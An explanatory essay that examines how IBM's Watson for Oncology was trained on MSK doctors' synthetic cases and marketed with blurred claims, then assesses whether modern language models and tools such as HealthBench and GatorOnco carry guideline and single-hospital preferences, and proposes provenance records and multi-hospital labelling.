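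IBM had some excuse for the word, because the project did begin with real records. Kelly's statement is much harder to defend. He made it about six months after MSK hired Cota to turn its patient records into usable data, and MSK would hardly have needed to do that if Watson had already absorbed them all. Two months later, MSK told STAT that IBM had chosen synthetic cases over historical ones. Kelly may have been repeating what his staff told him. But he said that spring that everyone involved must know what data had gone into the training, and Ginni Rometty, IBM's chief executive, had said much the same the previous September. By that standard, IBM should have corrected the product page.

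### Three products with one name

IBM sold three cancer products under the Watson name, and some of its claims described the other two better than Watson for Oncology. Watson for Genomics searched research papers for drugs that matched the mutations in a patient's tumour. Clinical Trial Matching looked for trials a patient could join.

The sales representative's "new approaches" sound like a description of Watson for Genomics. *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* (Lohr, 2021) reports that Watson for Genomics could sometimes point to treatments a patient's doctors might have missed. The only new treatments Watson for Oncology could suggest were ones that MSK's doctors already used and the local doctor didn't. In an investigation republished by Scientific American, IBM executives acknowledged that the system needed more data on real patients before it could find patterns and suggest cutting-edge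 treatments.

IBM's publicity made it easy to mistake its products for one machine. *Momentum Builds for IBM Watson's Moonshot*, a June 2017 IBM post, moved from a genomics study of 1,000 patients in North Carolina to Watson for Oncology, then reported that Clinical Trial Matching had cut screening time by 78%.

The customer figures have the same problem. STAT reported in 2018 that 230 hospitals used Watson for Oncology. But *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018) quotes IBM as saying that 230 hospitals used its "oncology and genomics offerings", and Kelly used the same figure for all three products together.

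IBM also seems to have changed which patients it counted. In the September 2017 fact sheet, it said Watson for Oncology had supported 14,000 people. In July 2018 it claimed 84,000 patients, almost double the number at the end of 2017, which implies a little over 42,000 by that December. The later figures probably include patients of the other products, since Watson for Oncology alone would have had to triple its patients in under four months.

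### What buyers came to believe

Jupiter Medical Center in Florida was one of the two American hospitals that had adopted Watson for Oncology by September 2017. K. Adam Lee, the hospital's medical director of thoracic oncology, said the staff told patients that using Watson was like getting another consultation, "but it's a worldwide consultation". Kerri Ward, an oncology nurse there, agreed and mentioned 300 journals, textbooks and a national clinical database. She also knew that MSK was supplying the clinical information.

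Robert Garrett, chief executive of the Hackensack Meridian hospital group in New Jersey, called the information in Watson "global". He understood that Watson had a database of how doctors around the world treated colon cancer and what had worked best, but it had no such database.

None of this proves that IBM told buyers the advice was international. Its press releases promoted MSK as the only trainer, from which specialists could infer that the advice reflected MSK's preferences. According to the medical blog Science-Based Medicine, it was well known among cancer doctors that MSK had its own way of doing things, which other centres might not share. A hospital executive or a patient would be less likely to know this. The misunderstanding matters most for patients, who have less reason to ask another doctor if they believe the world's experts have already approved a treatment.

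Jupiter made modest use of the system. A nurse spent about 90 minutes a week entering patients' details. When STAT's reporters visited, Watson recommended a chemotherapy for a 73-year-old with lung cancer that the oncologists had already picked. Sujal Shah, one of those oncologists, said the accompanying articles made him more confident in the choice, though he had learned nothing new from Watson.

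### Norden's slides

According to the slides, customers and IBM's own medical specialists had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". The slides described the advice as "often inaccurate", attributed this largely to how IBM and MSK had trained the system, and included criticism of MSK's departures from NCCN guidelines. Several employees, including developers and oncologists, had told Norden privately that the product was "very limited".

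The harshest criticism from a customer came from a doctor at Jupiter, who swore about the product and told IBM's executives, "We bought it for marketing and with hopes that you would achieve the vision." That same June, IBM was using Jupiter in its publicity. Its blog post about agreement rates included a photograph of Jupiter's tumour board and described how Watson had helped a lung cancer patient there.

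The post appeared under Norden's title, deputy chief health officer. It listed agreement rates of 83% at Bumrungrad in Thailand and, at Gil in South Korea, 73% for high-risk colon cancer and 49% for some gastric cancers. It concluded that artificial intelligence was "starting to prove its worth". Within weeks Norden was telling colleagues that such studies were unlikely to produce negative findings. He may have learned more in between, or the company's publicists may have written most of the post.

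Norden told his colleagues that sophisticated customers would want proof that Watson improved adherence to guidelines, saved money and raised the quality of care. He said the current system probably wouldn't do any of these. He advised against testing it in a rigorous study, warning that this would be "a very high-risk endeavor" that could embarrass IBM or seriously damage its business, because the company was already selling the product around the world.

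The slides also call for some caution because STAT saw only portions of them, and "often inaccurate" is not backed by a count. Norden may also have had an interest in this diagnosis of Watson's problems, since he suggested that working with Cota could supply the real-world evidence Watson lacked, and he left to join Cota in August. But the large Chinese breast cancer study supports what he said about departures from guidelines, and the Bangkok panel's verdicts support what he said about the quality of the advice.

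### Bevacizumab for a bleeding patient

One example in the slides was a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. Watson recommended combination chemotherapy with bevacizumab (Avastin).

Bevacizumab keeps a tumour from growing new blood vessels by blocking a protein that also helps healthy vessels maintain and repair their walls. Without that protein, healthy vessels bleed more easily and wounds heal more slowly. A lung tumour may also have grown into a large vessel, which can burst open as the drug destroys the tumour around it. If a patient is already bleeding, the drug makes it harder for the body to close the damaged vessel. The drug's American label therefore carried a boxed warning, the most serious kind, that it could cause "severe or fatal hemorrhage" and that doctors shouldn't give it to patients with serious bleeding.

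Chemotherapy with bevacizumab was a standard treatment for many patients with advanced lung cancer who were not bleeding. Watson may have learned this usual advice but missed the exception, because few of its training cases would have involved severe bleeding. A flowchart program needs only one rule to remove bevacizumab from the list when a patient is bleeding.

MSK's lung specialists presumably wouldn't have given the man bevacizumab either, so this example is poor evidence of institutional preference. It shows the program failing to reproduce the judgment of the doctors who trained it.

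### MSK's reply and its share of the revenue

MSK told STAT it believed the bevacizumab recommendation came from IBM's testing of the system and that no real patient had received it. It said this showed why testing matters and why the tool should supplement a doctor's judgement, never replace it. Caitlin Hool, its spokeswoman, said the critical documents reflected "the robust nature of the process" of building the product. She said Watson provided safe options but was "not equivalent to the cancer care delivered at MSK".

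Testing is meant to find dangerous errors, and MSK is right that the example doesn't show harm to anybody. But IBM was already selling the product, and STAT's report doesn't establish whether hospitals were using the version that made the mistake. Customers had reported some of the errors in the slides, so not all of them came from IBM's testing. The bevacizumab recommendation that worried the Bangkok panel was for a real patient, although that patient's own clinicians never saw it.

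Hool's last remark also corrected an impression the partnership had created. In *Here's How IBM Watson Health Is Transforming the Health Care Industry*, Lorenzetti (2016) wrote in Fortune that patients anywhere could get the same top-tier care as those who travelled to MSK's offices in Manhattan. The wording was Lorenzetti's, but the article drew on interviews with IBM and with Mark Kris, MSK's lead trainer.

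Kris disclosed in the same article that IBM and MSK had agreed to share revenue, an arrangement he compared to the licences that drug companies sign for new drugs. MSK therefore stood to earn money when other hospitals used the system. Neither side published the terms. Rometty and Lou Gerstner, a former IBM chairman, sat on MSK's board. In a 2017 deal, MSK also received equity in Cota, which was developing a joint product with IBM.

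The early sums were probably small. DiSanzo said hospitals paid $200 to $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought. If they paid for all 14,000 people in the September 2017 fact sheet, the fees totaled $2.8 million to $14 million, and MSK got an unknown share. But both partners expected far more, and IBM saw health care as a $200 billion market. The money gave MSK a reason to speak well of the product, and a hospital weighing MSK's assurance that the advice was safe should have known about it. Nothing suggests that the money influenced which treatments MSK's doctors marked green.

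### IBM's replies

IBM said the 2018 STAT report was "not an accurate or timely representation" of its product. It pointed to 11 software releases in the past year, which had added national guidelines for cancers "ranging from colon to liver", and said Watson for Oncology now covered 13 cancers. This was a reasonable answer to year-old slides, and national guidelines were one of the things Norden had wanted. But IBM gave no error rate for the old version or the new one, so hospitals couldn't tell from its response how often the advice was still wrong.

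Kelly responded at greater length in August 2018, after The Wall Street Journal had also criticised Watson. In his response, printed in Healthcare Innovation's *IBM pushes back on negative Watson Health stories* (2018), he said research had answered the question of whether Watson helps oncologists make better decisions with a "resounding 'yes'". His examples there, a contract with the Department of Veterans Affairs and a North Carolina study that found new, actionable mutations in 32% of patients, both concern Watson for Genomics. Miliard's *IBM responds to recent Watson media coverage* gives another example, an 80% rise in enrolment in breast cancer trials at the Mayo Clinic, which used Clinical Trial Matching. These may be real successes, but they don't show that Watson for Oncology recommended the right treatments.

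The 2017 fact sheet was at least about the right product. It cited the number of customers and patients, the early agreement studies, and testimonials from doctors and patients as evidence of a positive impact. But a harmful product could also have many customers, and testimonials come from people who are pleased.

Norden publicly gave a different answer to the lack of evidence, saying that IBM didn't need a clinical trial. In the 2017 investigation, he said nobody had run a randomised trial of parachutes for paratroopers because their value is obvious, and that bringing the best information to medical decisions was likewise "a no-brainer".

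Parachutes don't need a trial because almost everyone who jumps without one dies. A cancer patient without Watson still has a doctor, and better advice might raise survival by a few percentage points, a gain that nobody could detect without a careful comparison. Norden also assumed that Watson supplied the best information, although he reported in his own slides that its advice was often inaccurate.

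Yoon Sup Choi, a South Korean venture capitalist who wrote a book on artificial intelligence in health care, gave a less flattering explanation for the missing trial. He told the reporters that a poor result would be "really bad news to the whole IBM". His explanation was close to the reasoning in Norden's slides, which were still secret at the time.

Martin Kohn, IBM's chief medical scientist, had praised MSK's "vast database" when the partnership began, according to Zawya. He later told Lohr he had recommended that IBM first demonstrate narrow uses, such as predicting who would react badly to a particular drug, rather than cancer treatment advice. "I was told I didn't understand," he said.

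### Was any patient harmed?

The parts of the slides that STAT saw don't mention harm to any patient. Morris writes that "no patients were harmed", but the documents can't support that, because they record complaints about the advice, not what happened to the patients whose doctors received it.

By September 2017, IBM said it was pursuing studies of Watson's effect on doctors and patients but had finished none. The reporters found no independent study either. The later hospital studies mostly compared Watson's advice with decisions doctors had already made, so they couldn't detect harm caused by following it. Hospitals may have kept private records of incidents, but no published study was designed to count them.

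Without such a count, doctors could easily have missed harm. Suppose, for illustration, that bad advice seriously injured one patient in 1,000. That would be 84 injuries among IBM's 84,000 patients, or about one for every three of the 230 hospitals. Cancer patients often bleed, get infections or die during treatment, and a doctor who saw one such case would probably blame the disease or the drug.

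### The end of Watson for Oncology

The Wall Street Journal reported on 11 August 2018 that more than a dozen IBM partners and clients had halted or cut back their Watson cancer projects. MSK said publicly that month that its trainers were still enthusiastic about Watson's future and "encouraged by its progress." IBM discontinued Watson for Genomics at the end of 2020, and Lohr reports that it had shelved Watson for Oncology by July 2021.

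On 21 January 2022, IBM and the investment firm Francisco Partners announced the sale of Watson Health's data and analytics assets. The products they named were Health Insights, MarketScan, Clinical Development, Social Program Management, Micromedex and imaging software, but not Watson for Oncology. They did not disclose the price, which was reportedly more than $1 billion (Ridley, *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*). For Watson Health, IBM had spent more than $4 billion buying companies with medical data, billing records and scans.

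## Do today's language models carry the preferences of the doctors and guidelines behind them?

Cancer doctors are now trying out language models such as ChatGPT, which answer in ordinary prose. Watson for Oncology had one or two trainers for each cancer, whereas a language model learns from millions of documents by people who often disagree. Its developers may then train it on expert-written answers and on ratings of its own answers. A hospital can give it a guideline to consult, and developers may judge it using doctors' scoring sheets. Preferences can enter at each of these points. Researchers have good evidence that models lean towards American guidelines, but they have hardly begun to look for the habits of a single hospital in them.

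### The text a model learns from

A language model starts by learning to predict the next word in its training text. If 60% of the text on a clinical question follows American practice, a model that always gives the most likely answer will give the American answer every time. So training on many sources doesn't guarantee balanced advice.

Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural bias in large language models’ ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, tested for this with 30 invented patients who might need a scan. For each patient, an American guideline conflicted with one from France, Britain, Canada or a European body. The researchers asked three models which scan to order, first without naming a guideline and then naming one. The table shows how many of the 30 answers followed the guideline in question:

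| | o3 (American) | Mistral Large (French) | DeepSeek R1 (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guideline named: followed the American one | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| The same, with the questions in French | 26 | 24 | 25 |
| Told to follow the American guideline | 23 | 24 | 26 |
| Told to follow the other guideline | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| Told to follow the other guideline, with web search | 24 | 19 | 15 |
| Told to follow the other guideline, with its text attached | 27 | 24 | 26 |

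Even the French model, answering questions in French, mostly gave American advice. Naming another guideline helped little, but attaching its text solved most of the problem. This suggests that the models mainly lacked the text or couldn't recall it accurately. If they had a strong preference for American practice, they would have kept giving American advice even with the other guideline attached, and they did so for at most three to six of the 30 patients.

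The Danish doctors who tested Watson had no such remedy, because they couldn't attach a guideline to a question.

The researchers picked situations where the guidelines conflict, so the 27 out of 30 doesn't mean that 90% of European patients would get American advice. The test also covered scans, not cancer drugs, and newer models have since replaced the three models tested.

But newer models still have this problem. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, tested Google's Gemini models on 731 patient scenarios where the American and international editions of BMJ Best Practice, a clinical reference work, give different advice. Web search narrowed the gap on international advice by 4.2 percentage points, but the models still did much better when the researchers supplied the right guideline.

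Bazerbachi and colleagues blame the training text. Developers keep the details confidential, but 93% of the text used to train an earlier GPT model was in English. In a study of 77 lung cancer guidelines from around the world, American research supplied 30.6% of the citations, and no other country reached 15%. A model's heavy reliance on American trials may therefore be partly justified, since it may only reflect the available evidence.

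Guidelines reflect more than evidence, though. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) compares how American and German-speaking doctors decide who needs treatment for osteoporosis. Both groups have access to the same research, but the American guideline uses a risk calculator with about 10 variables, while the one used in German-speaking countries has more than 50.

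The language of a question can matter more outside medicine. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) reports that models from American companies assumed Chinese institutions in 43% of their answers to questions in Chinese and in under 1% of their answers to questions in English. A doctor therefore can't rely on the language of a question to make a model apply the right country's rules, or assume that it has no effect on which rules the model applies. *Dr. LLM Will See You Now* reports that when ChatGPT-4.5 was asked for advice on colorectal cancer screening in particular countries, its answers fitted Italian practice best and Romanian practice worst.

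Watson's users knew that MSK had trained it, but today's models are also poor at reporting where their advice comes from. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, drew 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines and wrote a conversation around each one. GPT-5 identified the recommendation in 79% of the conversations but gave the correct title of the guideline in only 30%. The weakest model did so in under 4%.

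### Giving the model a guideline

Developers can partly address this by tying a model to a library of guidelines. The American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) did so in May 2025, when Google Cloud (2025) announced an assistant that uses Gemini models to answer doctors' questions from ASCO's full set of guidelines. *How the AI-Powered ASCO® Guidelines Assistant Is Improving Clinical Decision-Making*, in The ASCO Post, reports that the assistant cites a source for everything it generates. A doctor who distrusts an answer can look up the guideline behind it, which wasn't possible with MSK's preferences. But the guidelines come from an American society, so a doctor in Copenhagen would still get American recommendations.

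Google's conversational medical system, AMIE, works in a similar way. *Position* (2026), which argues that medical AI neglects patients' real outcomes, notes that the part of AMIE that plans treatment searches only for guidelines. The paper objects that professional bodies update guidelines very rarely, so a model can cite its source accurately and still be out of date, as Watson often was.

CSCO AI, a Chinese assistant, stores knowledge as a network of linked facts and isn't a language model. According to Wu and colleagues, it combines guidelines, patient data and expert consensus, and it matched doctors' choices for 80.4% of 537 breast cancer patients. The expert consensus could carry preferences much as MSK's labels did.

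A guideline also leaves room for preference when it permits several treatments. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, built 1,586 test questions from NCCN guidelines, and in 920 of them the model must choose between permitted options. After surgery for stage III colon cancer, for example, the guideline allows both FOLFOX and CAPOX, and the choice depends on things like the patient's other illnesses and how long they want treatment to last. If the question doesn't include those facts, the model has to choose whichever option its training favoured.

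Doctors can also read the same guideline differently. For *CancerGUIDE* (2025), 13 oncologists read 121 patients' notes and marked the path each patient should take through the NCCN guideline. Two oncologists independently marked 11 of the notes, and their treatments matched 63.6% of the time on average. The sample is small, but these oncologists had the same notes and guideline. A model trained or graded on one oncologist's answers would take on that person's reading of the guideline.

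### Ratings from doctors

Developers often improve a model by asking people which of two answers they prefer. A common method gives each answer a score, and the gap between two answers' scores predicts how often raters will choose one answer over the other. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, while a setting called β limits how far the model moves from its earlier behaviour.

Suppose the model starts out equally likely to recommend drug A or drug B, and 80% of raters prefer the answer that recommends A. The odds among raters are 4 to 1. Once training has finished, the model's odds of recommending A are

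4^(1/β) to 1

With β at 1, the model recommends A 80% of the time, like the raters. With β at 0.5, the odds rise to 16 to 1, so it recommends A 94% of the time. As with Watson's labels, the calculation doesn't include which drug keeps patients alive longer.

Raters judge how clear, complete and polite an answer is, as well as its choice of treatment. A developer can recruit hundreds of raters from many countries, which IBM never did. But Bazerbachi and colleagues suspect that many raters apply American standards.

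Ratings can also come from users. OncoDaily reposted a request for doctors to press "thumbs up" or "thumbs down" buttons so that ASCO's team can improve its assistant. If the team uses those votes to choose between possible answers, the habits of the doctors who vote most will influence what everyone else sees.

### HealthBench and its 262 doctors

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) tests models on 5,000 health conversations. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it. Doctors wrote a rubric for each conversation, a list of criteria that add points for good advice and deduct points for harmful advice. A second language model checks an answer against each criterion, and the answer's score is its points divided by the maximum possible.

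Although a test like this doesn't train a model by itself, a developer builds the doctors' views into the product by releasing whichever version scores best or by training the model to meet similar rubrics.

HealthBench drew on far more doctors than Watson did, and they often disagreed. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 of the doctors on whether an answer met a criterion. Usually two doctors judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The doctors said "met" 77% of the time. Two doctors answering at random at that rate would disagree in 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or about 35%, of cases. The real doctors' disagreement rate was only a little over a third lower than that.

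Few of the doctors were consistently strict or lenient. The doctor's identity explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts and the criterion explained 15.8%, while the other 82% depended on the particular case. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when a conversation lacked important information, but didn't change when the medical question itself was uncertain.

That last result seems to conflict with the idea that doctors disagree most where evidence is thin. Doctors are probably judging a different kind of question in HealthBench. Two doctors who would choose different drugs can still agree that an answer should have admitted the uncertainty or told the patient to go to hospital. The analysis also can't detect a habit that all the doctors share.

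OpenAI kept the doctors' individual verdicts and used them to check its automated grader. The grader agreed with the doctors about as well as they agreed with each other.

Some contradictions remained in the rubrics. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 of the conversations for Japan in *JHealthBench-L* and found a rubric that awarded 7 points for advising a patient to stop a medicine and deducted 10 for the same advice. They attribute such conflicts to several doctors writing criteria that nobody reconciled.

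A rubric written for one country can reject correct advice in another. One conversation about chest pain came from Brazil, and its rubric required the Brazilian emergency numbers. Researchers translated the conversation into Japanese and collected 54 answers from 18 models. None of the answers met that criterion, although most told the user to call 119, the correct number in Japan. After Japanese doctors adapted the rubric, 48 of the same 54 answers passed.

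In conversations whose wording stayed the same, 17.7% of verdicts flipped when the doctors had changed the criterion. The automated grader changed its verdict in 7.3% of cases even when nothing had changed, so the new criteria accounted for roughly 10 of those 17.7 percentage points. But the models' average score across all 79 conversations rose by less than 3 points out of 100, and their ranking hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at the ranking would have seen no problem with the translated test.

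HealthBench covers general health questions. In a test closer to cancer treatment, *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), two oncologists labelled the same 50 tumour-board cases. One agreed with the test's reference labels on all 50 cases and the other on 34. The paper suggests that one may have applied the written definitions strictly while the other followed preferred clinical practice. A model's score on such a test would depend on which oncologist supplied the reference labels.

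Written standards can also influence what counts as an improvement in doctors' decisions. Bergamaschi and colleagues asked nine primary care physicians to plan care for 200 invented patients, with and without advice from a Gemini model. The share of plans that followed BMJ Best Practice rose from 50.5% to 70.0% with the advice. BMJ Best Practice gives expert opinion where evidence is scarce, so some of the rise could reflect conformity to those experts. But most of the rise came from doctors omitting fewer necessary steps, which is easier to accept as a real improvement.

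### Comparing models with tumour boards

Wu and colleagues' review includes 15 studies of language models that advise on cancer treatment. Ten are German, and the studies range from 10 to 171 cases. Most tested versions of ChatGPT that OpenAI has since replaced, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. All 15 compared the model with the decisions of local tumour boards, so they have the same weakness as the Watson agreement studies.

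The results also depended heavily on the method. ChatGPT-3.5 scored 16%, 50% and 83% in three German breast cancer studies that used different cases and instructions. The study with the lowest score also used a rating scale instead of counting matches.

German researchers sometimes translated case files into English before giving them to a model. For *Large language model processing capabilities of ChatGPT 4.0*, they translated their board's files because GPT models learn mostly from English text. This may have improved the answers, but it makes the results a weaker guide for a German hospital whose doctors would type in German.

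*Clinical evaluation of large language model recommendations in melanoma* describes a more careful design with newer models, including ChatGPT-5 Thinking. The researchers also compared the models' recommendations with a tumour board's decisions. They gave the models the NCCN and European melanoma guidelines from the year of each patient's diagnosis, so the models and the board worked from similar knowledge.

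Individual doctors' decisions are an even more doubtful standard for judging models. Zhang and colleagues gave nine models 419 published colorectal cancer cases, and in 66% of them no model recommended the treatment the patient had received. But doctors tend to publish unusual cases, and the researchers say a mismatch doesn't prove that a model lacked knowledge of the guidelines.

Li, Kalisa and colleagues (2025), in *The imitation game*, gave four models the cases of five sarcoma patients whom boards at 21 German and Austrian hospitals had already assessed. They told each model to act as a panel of German experts and asked it about each patient 21 times. The models cited the German guideline in only 25% to 55% of their answers.

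For a patient with a tumour in the groin, the most common plan among the 21 hospitals, recommended by only three of them, began with chemotherapy and hyperthermia. No model ever recommended it. Three of the four models most often recommended plans that no hospital had, so they were not copying a German hospital. We can't tell from their answers whose practice they followed, if anyone's.

For another patient, 11 of the 21 hospitals recommended surgery alone, and all four models recommended it every time. Three of the models were on settings that reduce random variation, which would make their answers repetitive. But the researchers couldn't change that setting for OpenAI's o1, and it also gave the same answer 21 times. Surgery alone may well be the best treatment for this patient, but a doctor who asked any of these models would have had no hint that nearly half of the specialist hospitals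 recommended something else.

### A model trained at one hospital

A model that learned from a single hospital would be the most likely to repeat Watson's problem. The University of Florida has built one, GatorOnco, for colorectal cancer. Lyu, Peng and colleagues further trained an open model from Meta on biomedical text, more than half of which came from the university health system's clinical notes (*An agentic generative large language model for treatment planning of colorectal cancer*, 2026).

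Three of the hospital's oncologists then chose 395 real patients and recorded the treatment each should have. At least two oncologists labelled every case independently, and a senior colleague settled any disagreement that remained. The oncologists also updated old treatment plans to match current NCCN standards. MSK invented patients partly because real records contained outdated treatments, but updating those treatments can make the records usable.

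The researchers used 316 of the cases to develop the model. In the last stage of training, the model wrote several plans for a patient, and each plan received a reward:

R = G × (1 + 0.5 × D)

G is 1 if the plan has the right general type of treatment, such as chemotherapy, and 0 if it doesn't. D measures how much the plan's drugs overlap with those the oncologists chose, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

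Suppose the oncologists chose FOLFOX for a patient who could equally well have CAPOX. A plan with FOLFOX gets a reward of 1.5. CAPOX shares one of its two main drugs with FOLFOX, so D is 0.5 and a plan with CAPOX gets 1.25. The training method then rescales rewards within each group of plans. If half the plans say FOLFOX and half say CAPOX, the rescaled rewards are +1 and −1, the same as if CAPOX had received no reward. Over many such patients, the model would learn to prefer FOLFOX because Florida's oncologists did.

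Unlike Watson, GatorOnco searches the NCCN guidelines while it works and shows its reasoning, so a doctor can check whether a treatment is permitted. That check wouldn't expose the preference in this example, because the guideline permits both treatments.

Five of the hospital's oncologists, two of whom had helped label the cases, rated plans for the 79 remaining patients without knowing who or what had written them. On a five-point scale, they gave GatorOnco 4.09 for correctness and the oncologists' own plans 4.11. Both scored 4.22 for safety. These scores are consistent with the model having learned good medicine, but also with it having learned how Florida's oncologists like to treat colorectal cancer.

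Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their results come from a single institution, and they call GatorOnco a prototype that isn't ready for patient care. They haven't tested it at another hospital, so nobody knows how much of its advice reflects local habit. No published study seems to measure a single hospital's preferences in ChatGPT, Gemini or another general model, either. The Florida team plans to release its 79 test cases with identifying details removed, and oncologists elsewhere could then say how they would treat those patients.

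## What should be disclosed about training cases, and what do the rules require?

The University of Florida team reported how many oncologists had labelled GatorOnco's training cases and how a senior colleague settled their disagreements. IBM published no comparable account of Watson for Oncology while it was selling the product, though readers can now assemble most of one from STAT's reporting, MSK's conference abstracts and the hospital studies. Such an account is a provenance record, which states where the training cases and labels came from, who made them, when and how.

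### A provenance record for Watson for Oncology

The third column shows whether a hospital could have learned each fact in mid-2017, before STAT's first investigation. The last column gives a mistaken belief the fact would have corrected.

| Entry | What the record would contain | Could a buyer have known? | Belief it would have corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the cases | MSK doctors, with IBM engineers | Partly: IBM advertised MSK as the only trainer | The advice comes from doctors worldwide |
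| Who labelled them | One or two MSK doctors per cancer | No | All of MSK's specialists agreed on the advice |
| Cases per cancer | 106 (ovarian) to 635 (lung) in July 2017 | No | The amount of data removes any bias |
| Real patients? | Some at first; later mainly synthetic | Barely: a 2013 abstract mentioned "manufactured" cases, but IBM's product page said "historical" | Watson knows how similar patients fared |
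| Date | Work began by 2012; dates of individual labels unpublished | Partly | The advice reflects the latest findings |
| Guideline followed | None consistently; the trainers knew the NCCN guidelines but used their own judgement | No | Watson works out its advice from guidelines and articles |
| Known departures | Some from the NCCN guidelines; no published list | No | A green treatment is standard American care |
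| How trainers settled disagreements | By discussion; no published rule or count | No | Green means that specialists agree |
| Software version | Numbered releases, such as 17.3 | Yes, for its own copy | One hospital's agreement rate applies to every copy |

Norden's slides already contained several of the missing facts, so IBM could have disclosed them to buyers without doing any research. Nigam Shah, the Stanford professor, told STAT that IBM had probably taken the kind of calculated risk that marketing increasingly allows, but he added that "not everybody can spot it, so it's not honest."

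The entry on who labelled the cases is still uncertain. Scientific American reported that a couple of dozen MSK doctors trained the system. Watson covered seven cancers at the time, or about three doctors for each, and three attended the bladder cancer session. Norden's slides give one or two for each cancer. Perhaps several specialists came to the meetings while one or two did most of the work. A proper record would give the number of doctors for each cancer and describe what each one did. It wouldn't need their names, but it should include their specialties and years in practice. Experience can affect recommendations: in the study by Licata and colleagues, breast oncologists who had recently finished training recommended chemotherapy more often.

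A list of known departures from the guideline would have been the most useful entry for a hospital, because its doctors could have checked each one. To make the list, IBM would have had to compare every label with the guideline. At five minutes a case, the 635 lung cases would have taken about 53 hours.

### Norden's two remedies

The first of two improvements to the system listed in Norden's slides was to add cases until they reflected "MSK practice patterns", with statisticians helping to set the minimum number.

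A sensible minimum number of training cases would apply to each important complication as well as to each cancer, because doctors who invent their patients can write ten with severe bleeding in an afternoon. Trainers who chose cases at random would need many more to cover a rare complication. If it affects a share p of patients, the chance that n random cases all lack it is (1 − p)^n, so they would need about 3/p cases to be 95% sure of including at least one. That is 149 cases for a complication that affects one patient in 50, and 598 for one that affects one in 200.

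Adding training cases mainly takes specialists' time. If a doctor needs 20 minutes to write and label a case, then 400 more cases for each of 13 cancers would take about 1,730 hours, or most of a working year for one person. The extra cases might well have prevented mistakes like recommending bevacizumab for a bleeding patient. They would also have made the system copy MSK more faithfully, as Norden's own wording suggests, so they would not have helped a hospital in Copenhagen that disagreed with MSK.

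Norden's second remedy was to base the advice on standard guidelines, adapt it to each location and have MSK identify its own approaches within the system. After colon surgery, for example, the screen might show FOLFOX and CAPOX as options the guideline permits, with a label showing which one MSK's doctors usually choose.

This deals with institutional preference directly, but somebody has to maintain it. Covering thirteen cancers in ten countries could mean tracking 130 guidelines that change at different times. Guidelines also don't cover every case, as the Dutch tests of Oncoguide showed. Where they don't, MSK's opinion would be the only advice on the screen, though it would be labeled as MSK's.

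IBM had good reason to do both of the things Norden presented as alternatives, because they correct different faults. A larger set of cases helps with kinds of patients who are rare in the training data, and the guideline version helps doctors recognise a preference.

### Labels from several hospitals

A third remedy is to have several hospitals label the same cases without seeing each other's answers. The number of hospitals needed depends on how evenly practice is divided. Suppose every hospital has a fixed habit of giving either A or B to a certain kind of patient, and the developer picks hospitals at random. The chance that both habits appear among the labels is:

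| Hospitals labelling the case | Practice split 50–50 | Practice split 80–20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 32% |
| 3 | 75% | 48% |
| 5 | 94% | 67% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 89% |

A single hospital's labels can never reveal disagreement between hospitals, however many cases it labels. Labels from five hospitals would usually reveal an even split, though five American hospitals could still miss a treatment that is common only in Asia. Five sets of labels cost about five times as much as one, but the developer can save money by first sending every hospital a sample of cases, then collecting extra labels only for the kinds of patient on which the hospitals disagree.

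The developer then has to decide what to do with the disagreement. If the program shows only the majority's choice, the minority's disappears again. The alternative is to keep the votes. When 14 of 20 hospitals choose A, the label becomes 70% A and 30% B instead of simply A. If the program gives A a probability f, a common measure of its error is

−0.7 log f − 0.3 log(1 − f)

which is smallest when f is 0.7. Training therefore pushes the program towards the real split, and the screen can show it.

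A split vote is harder to use than a green mark, especially for a generalist who wants to know what to prescribe. But the generalist can still choose the more popular treatment, and will know that a specialist who prefers the other one isn't making a mistake. The vote doesn't show which treatment works better, since 14 hospitals can follow the same bad practice.

### Keeping evidence and preference apart

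Watson's trainers had to express everything with three colours. In the bladder cancer session, they could record that a treatment had no randomised trial behind it only by choosing a colour, and the same colour might mean something different for another patient. A better form would have separate boxes for the evidence, the trainers' choice and the reason for it. For bladder removal after failed chemotherapy, the evidence box would contain "no randomised trial", and the reason box would contain the surgeon's experience that the operation seldom cures such patients.

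Filling in the boxes takes longer than choosing a colour, but it would save time later. When a new trial appears, an engineer could search for every label that relied on the older study and send only those cases back to the doctors. As far as anyone has reported, Mark Kris and his colleagues could not do this when lung cancer guidelines changed within a week.

The distinction between trial evidence and expert preference also matters when doctors disagree. At Gil Medical Center in South Korea, patients sat in a room with five doctors and a screen showing Watson's advice. Uhn Lee, who ran the programme, told STAT, in an article carried by Scientific American, that this weakened the tradition of deferring to the senior doctor. A junior doctor could point to the survival rate beside the recommended treatment, and a senior colleague would find it humiliating to insist on another. This is healthy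 if a good trial supports the recommendation, but if the recommendation reflects a preference in New York, the senior doctor may be giving way to another hospital's habit.

Developers can't completely separate evidence from preference. Two experts can read the same trials and weight them differently, so the evidence box will contain some judgement. But a reader who can see which trials the expert used can at least dispute the weighting.

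### Why doctors may not want a localised system

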